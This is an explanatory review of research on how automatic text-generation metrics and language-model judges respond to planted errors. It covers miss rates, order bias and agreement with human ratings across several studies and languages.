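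An edit may also damage more than the criterion it targets. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *DEMETR*, object that many of the 2021 perturbations change more than one aspect of the text and that nobody checked them by hand. For example, many standard lists of stop words include "not", so a template that drops stop words to damage fluency can turn "the banana is not ripe" into "banana ripe". If the metric's score then falls sharply, the tester can't tell whether the broken grammar or the reversed meaning caused the drop.

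Finally, the data are in English. Karpinska and colleagues note that the translation tests cover only Chinese to English, and the templates may not carry over to other languages. Word order is freer in Hindi than in English, for example, so jumbling the words may harm a Hindi sentence less. Testing a metric in another language would require new edited texts and new human penalties.

### Counting and grading instead

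*DEMETR* avoids several of these problems. It contains about 31,000 examples, translated into English from ten languages, with 35 kinds of perturbation. Karpinska and colleagues edited machine translations instead of references, so even the unedited text differs from the reference, as it would in practice. They made some of the edits by hand and checked the automatic ones. They put edits that unavoidably harm two qualities in a separate "mixed" category. Deleting a subject, for example, removes information and breaks the grammar.

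The main measure is the percentage of cases in which the damaged text scores lower than the original, with no credit for a tie. It doesn't require penalties assigned by people or depend on how much of its scale a metric uses. BERTScore's scores usually fell only slightly, but they fell in 98% of cases.

Counting ignores the size of the fall, however. A metric that takes off 0.001 for a negation and 0.3 for a missing full stop gets full marks on both. Karpinska and colleagues therefore label each kind of error minor, major or critical and calculate a second measure:

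sensitivity = (score of original − score of damaged text) / (score of original − score of an empty string)

Suppose that the original scores 0.95, the damaged text 0.93 and an empty string 0.75. The damage lowers the score by 0.02, a tenth of the 0.20 that the tester expects as the largest fall. Expressing the fall as a fraction corrects for a metric's narrow range, though Karpinska and colleagues call it a rough estimate because it depends heavily on the score for the empty string. They used a single full stop instead, since most metrics don't accept empty input. The severity labels are also the researchers' own, so the design can show that a metric's score falls more for a minor error than for a critical one, but not how far each score should have fallen.

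The same counting works for judges that compare texts instead of scoring them. KC shows the judge an original and a damaged version and counts how often it picks the original. It presents each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever text comes first. One edit pads the text with repeated sentences, so a judge biased towards longer texts will choose the worse version. With only ten texts per language, though, the study is more useful as a demonstration of the design than as a measurement. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) describes a larger test, which starts from long answers to 500 prompts and has 22 categories of perturbation. People helped produce the edits. Some categories, like the invariant templates of 2021, preserve quality.

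Researchers can also vary the amount of damage. Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, swapped words, dropped words or repeated phrases in news articles, increasing the damage in steps from none to the maximum. They expected each metric's score to fall at every step. A test with a single level of damage can miss failures of this pattern. For example, the score of NUBIA, a trained metric, fell to 0.24 as more words were dropped, then rose to 0.36 when only a few were left.

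Koch and colleagues call the lack of human ratings their most significant limitation. Without them, a steady decline shows that the metric responds to the damage, but not how steep the decline should be. They expected a sharp fall for negation, which they didn't grade, but could not say how large. The 2021 procedure provides a human figure for comparison, but only one per template.

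## Which errors metrics and language-model judges miss

Khapra and his co-authors tested 25 metrics in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They first correlated the metrics' scores with existing human ratings on each criterion, then applied the perturbation templates and calculated deviation scores. The templates exposed faults in some of the metrics that correlated best with the human ratings.

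### Correlations with individual criteria

The paper reports 271 correlations between a metric and a human criterion. It counts 228 of them (84%) as poor (below 0.3), 35 as moderate (0.3 to 0.5) and 2 as high (above 0.5). These add up to 265, and the paper doesn't explain the other six.

The moderate correlations are mostly in question generation and data-to-text generation. In question generation, most metrics correlated moderately with fluency. BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore, another metric that compares embeddings, also correlated moderately with answerability. In data-to-text generation, BLEURT correlated moderately with fluency, correctness and text structure, although its developers had fitted it to ratings of translations.

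DEB, a dialogue metric that Sai and Khapra had introduced a year earlier, uses a BERT-based model tuned on human judgments of overall quality, but it correlated weakly with human ratings on the individual criteria. The paper concludes that tuning a metric for overall quality doesn't make it agree with people on more specific criteria. The weak correlation may also be partly because some ratings concern a whole conversation, such as whether the bot asks enough questions, while DEB scores single replies.

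### Changes of meaning that barely lower the score

BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore were among the metrics that correlated best with human judgments. In translation, however, their scores fell too little when a template added a negation, substituted an antonym, or changed a name or number. One likely reason is that these edits leave most of the sentence intact. Antonyms also tend to occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings can be close together.

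Learned metrics seem to lower their scores for a negation, but by much less than people would. In *DEMETR*, BERTScore nearly always gave a damaged translation a lower score, if only slightly. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, also tested learned metrics on negation, among many other errors. A metric passed if its average score kept falling as they added more damage. The metrics passed most of the tests, and negation is not listed among the failures. Because the drop in score is small, a translation that reverses the meaning could still outscore a correct one with unusual wording.

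The 2021 tests found similar gaps in the other five tasks:

| Task | Edits that metrics under-penalised | Metrics affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Replacing a reply with a generic one, such as "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | All those tested |
| Question generation | Dropping or changing the question word; changing names | Most, including two designed for questions |
| Image captioning | Changing gender, attributes or the order of objects | ViLBERTScore, then a leading captioning metric |
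| Data-to-text | Adding random text; dropping names | Most |
| Summarization | Reordering or repeating sentences; replacing nouns with pronouns | Most |

The captioning result matters because many captioning systems default to the genders and objects most common in their training data, and ViLBERTScore would do little to reveal the resulting errors.

The dialogue result is less clear. Annotators penalized generic replies heavily because a system that often produces them is undesirable. But a single "ok, thanks" can be a good reply, and a metric that scores one reply at a time can't measure how often the system gives it.

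Some metrics handled particular edits well. BLEURT and MoverScore lowered their scores appropriately when words were jumbled, but BERTScore did not. BERTScore and MoverScore kept their scores fairly steady when "2 hours" became "two hours", while BLEURT was less reliable. BERTScore also gave high scores to alternative correct references. In captioning, ViLBERTScore and an older metric, SPICE, had complementary strengths, so the paper suggests combining metrics.

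### Faults that come from a metric's design

Khapra and colleagues used one human-written text as the hypothesis and others as references, so even the undamaged text differed from its reference, as it would in normal use. Their tests found a problem with shortened summaries.

BERTScore combines precision (how well the words of the generated text match the reference) with recall (how well the generated text covers the words of the reference). When the researchers cut off the end of a summary, recall fell but precision rose, so the combined score did not fall. They suggest that different summaries of the same article are more alike at the start than at the end, so the remaining words matched the reference better on average. They recommend reporting precision and recall separately, or giving recall more weight.

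A second fault affected MAUVE, which compares collections of generated and human texts. It represents each text by a language model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in passages of about 256 tokens. With the default model, GPT-2, MAUVE fell by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start and by 99.4% when they were at the end. GPT-2 relies mostly on nearby words, so its state at the last token contains little about the opening. With RoBERTa instead, the score fell by at least 89% wherever the random tokens were, but this version still did not penalise sentences in the wrong order.

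A third metric, UniEval, scores a summary by the probability that a language model answers "yes" to yes-or-no questions about it. Real summaries averaged 0.864, but a text that contained no summary, only a claim to be coherent, consistent and relevant, scored 0.905. ROUGE-L, a word-matching metric, correctly gave that text a lower score than the real summaries, 0.126 compared with 0.286.

BLEU passed every translation test in the study, even though learned metrics agree better with human ratings. The tests damaged good texts, which almost always changes some n-grams and so lowers the BLEU score, as it should. They didn't measure BLEU's main weakness, which is that it gives low scores to good paraphrases.

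### Three ways to use a language model as a judge

In 2024, Khapra and colleagues at AI4Bharat applied the same approach to language-model judges in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. Their test, FBI, contains 2,400 altered answers, of which 1,884 have one of 22 kinds of error and 516 are harmless rewordings. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and most of the alterations, and graduate students checked that each error deserved a penalty.

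The five judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B and Prometheus 2, a smaller model trained for evaluation. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe an earlier generation of judges. The team used them in three ways:

- **Single-answer judging:** The judge scores the original and the altered answer separately. It misses an error if the score doesn't change.
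- **Pairwise judging:** The judge compares the two answers and can choose one or declare a tie. The team ran each comparison in both orders, and the judge had to choose the original each time.
- **Reference-based judging:** The judge scores the altered answer with the original beside it as a reference. It misses an error if it gives full marks.

The paper's main finding is that judges missed errors in over half of cases on average, but the rate varied widely. When judges scored single answers using a simple prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, the miss rates calculated from the published counts were 48% for GPT-4-Turbo, 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 69% for Claude 3 Opus and 76% for Llama-3-70B. The next table shows GPT-4-Turbo's miss rates for some of the 22 kinds of error, using one of the better prompts for each method.

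| Error | Single answer | Pairwise | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 80% | 93% | 14% |
| Grammar | 57% | 64% | 11% |
| Wrong chronological or logical order | 75% | 97% | 66% |
| Loss of coherence | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Wrong name | 51% | 28% | 9% |
| Wrong number | 59% | 40% | 8% |
| Fact turned into its opposite | 46% | 27% | 0% |
| Important fact removed | 64% | 87% | 52% |
| Wrong assumption about the request | 85% | 98% | 62% |
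| Calculation error | 23% | 27% | 4% |
| Wrong final answer after correct working | 44% | 34% | 1% |
| All 22 kinds | 48% | 50% | 21% |

GPT-4-Turbo was best at detecting incoherent passages and faulty calculations. It was poor at detecting omissions, steps in the wrong order and unjustified assumptions about the request. When comparing two answers, it chose the one with the wrong assumption in 65 of 81 cases.

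The judge chose the altered, worse answer in only 71 of the 911 pairwise failures. In another 458, its verdict changed when the two answers swapped places, and the remaining 382 were ties. The test was right to count inconsistent verdicts as failures, but a user who averaged the verdicts from both orders would still get some useful information from them.

### Why a reference helped

Wrong names and numbers became much easier to catch when the judge had the original answer as a reference, because it only had to find the difference between two nearly identical texts. Without a reference, it had to recognise the error from its own knowledge.

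But the scoring rule also made success easier, because any mark below 10 counted as catching the error, even if the judge had taken off the point for something else. This could happen often, since the judges also marked down harmless rewordings. GPT-4-Turbo gave these full marks in only 63% of cases, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 33% and Llama-3-70B in 13%. Llama appeared to catch at least 95% of errors in each of the four main groups, but it marked down almost everything.

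The same trade-off appears in single-answer judging. With the simple prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 48% of errors and changed its score for 29% of the harmless rewordings. With a detailed rubric, it changed its score for 4% of the rewordings but missed 67% of errors. The rubric made the scores less responsive to every kind of edit, perhaps partly because its scale had only three points. Extending the scale to five points helped slightly.

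### When a judge names an error but keeps the score

A language-model judge writes its explanation and its score as separate parts of one output, and the two may not match. It may mention a spelling mistake and still give the answer full marks. On a three-point scale, an error that deserves a small penalty may be too minor to lower the score by a whole point.

To see how often this happened, the FBI team took the explanations for altered answers whose scores had not changed and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether each one reported any mistake. With the simple prompt, 140 of 904 explanations did. Counting these as successes would reduce GPT-4-Turbo's miss rate from 48% to 41%. The lower figure may be too low, since an explanation could have mentioned a fault other than the planted one.

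The gap was larger when the prompt told the judge to look for fabricated content. With that prompt, the judge's explanations mentioned a mistake in 111 of the 356 cases where its scores missed a factual error. Someone who uses only the scores for fact-checking could therefore miss much of what the judge found.

### Newer judges on planted errors

More recent models do well at checking an answer against a source. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions with supporting passages. They altered one fact throughout the passages, such as changing a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%, and had the models answer the questions from the altered passages. Each model then judged all the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

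The judges caught between 78% and 91% of answers that repeated the false claim, depending on the judge and on which model had written the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best judge for every set of answers. Judges found the error only 67% of the time when an answer gave both the true and the false version.

The judges also raised few false alarms. They gave 42 verdicts on answers that stated the true fact despite the altered passages, and flagged none of them. They did flag some other answers that avoided the planted claim, but people who reviewed 25 of these cases found no clear false alarm, and many of the answers contained a different error.

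These results can't be compared directly with FBI's. In FBI, GPT-4-Turbo missed 54% of factual errors when it had to rely on its own knowledge, and 11% when it had a reference. The newer judges missed 9–22%, but they had to find a contradiction in a set of passages and report it explicitly, which is harder than taking a point off an answer that differs from its reference. The newer study shows that current judges can catch most false claims when they have the evidence. It didn't test spelling, sequence errors or omissions, where the 2024 judges were weakest.

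*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) tested two small, older judges on a wider range of errors. On a scale of 1 to 5, the judge Themis typically gave 2 to summaries with a changed name or an antonym and 4 to those with a wrong tense. This order of severity is sensible, and the two edits penalised most are among those that the 2021 metrics under-penalised. But the researchers kept only summaries whose rating had changed, so the study can't show how often the judges missed an error.

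### Agreement with people across languages

Planted errors have a known right answer, but judges also compare texts where the only standard is which one people prefer. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of responses in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Urdu, Norwegian and Yoruba. Annotators chose the better response or a tie on each of five criteria. The study appeared in November 2026, but its twelve judges, which include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier.

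Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators most often, in 68.8% of cases. Always choosing the most common verdict for each language and criterion would have matched them in 66.0%. This comparison slightly understates the judges' performance, because ties made up 95% of the safety verdicts and 72% of those on truthfulness. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of the three possible verdicts, Gemini scored 49.4 and the most-common-verdict baseline 28.3. The judges' main error was choosing a winner where the annotators saw a tie.

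The stronger judges were much less sensitive to the order of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 kept 83–87% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026), a study from IIT Madras, tested the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 493 pairs of answers. The researchers generated one answer in each pair to satisfy a medical criterion and the other to violate it. The model changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs. Some of the generated answers may not have been true opposites, and the result is weak evidence about larger or newer judges.

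Asking judges for explanations did not reliably improve the verdicts. When a judge disagreed with the human preference, people who read only its explanation could identify the judge's choice in 87% of cases and the human choice in 2%. The explanations here mostly gave a coherent defence of the wrong choice, whereas in FBI they sometimes mentioned an error that the score did not reflect. Judging each criterion in a separate call lowered macro-F1 by 3 points when the judges also had to explain their verdicts.

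Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges often favoured responses from related models, by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve combinations. Selvam and Ghosh found almost no such bias when judges looked for planted errors. Judges caught these errors 0.5 percentage points less often in answers from their own model, a difference that could easily be chance. The two findings are compatible because the preference was strongest for naturalness and overall quality, which judges can't check against a source.

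The judges agreed with annotators most in Hindi, where the median macro-F1 was 56.2, against 35.4–44.5 in the other languages. This may reflect how rarely Hindi annotators chose ties, rather than the judges understanding Hindi better than English. Annotators called only 2% of Hindi pairs a tie on overall quality, compared with 33.5% in Urdu, and judges that rarely choose ties will do better where people rarely do. Hindi and Urdu each had only 20 instructions, and a single annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it.

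An average across languages can also hide a judge's failure in one of them. When judging safety in Yoruba, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models agreed with people only 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

Researchers have done little to check judges in most languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers in a major archive of language research that mention language-model judges, but only 33 that use them in multilingual settings or for languages with little training data. Many of the 33 rely on a single judge, and according to the survey, researchers tend to trust its verdicts too readily. A judge's agreement with human raters in English doesn't justify using it for Tamil or Gujarati. A team working in those languages needs human ratings for its own task, like those *IndicMT Eval*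 provides for translation.
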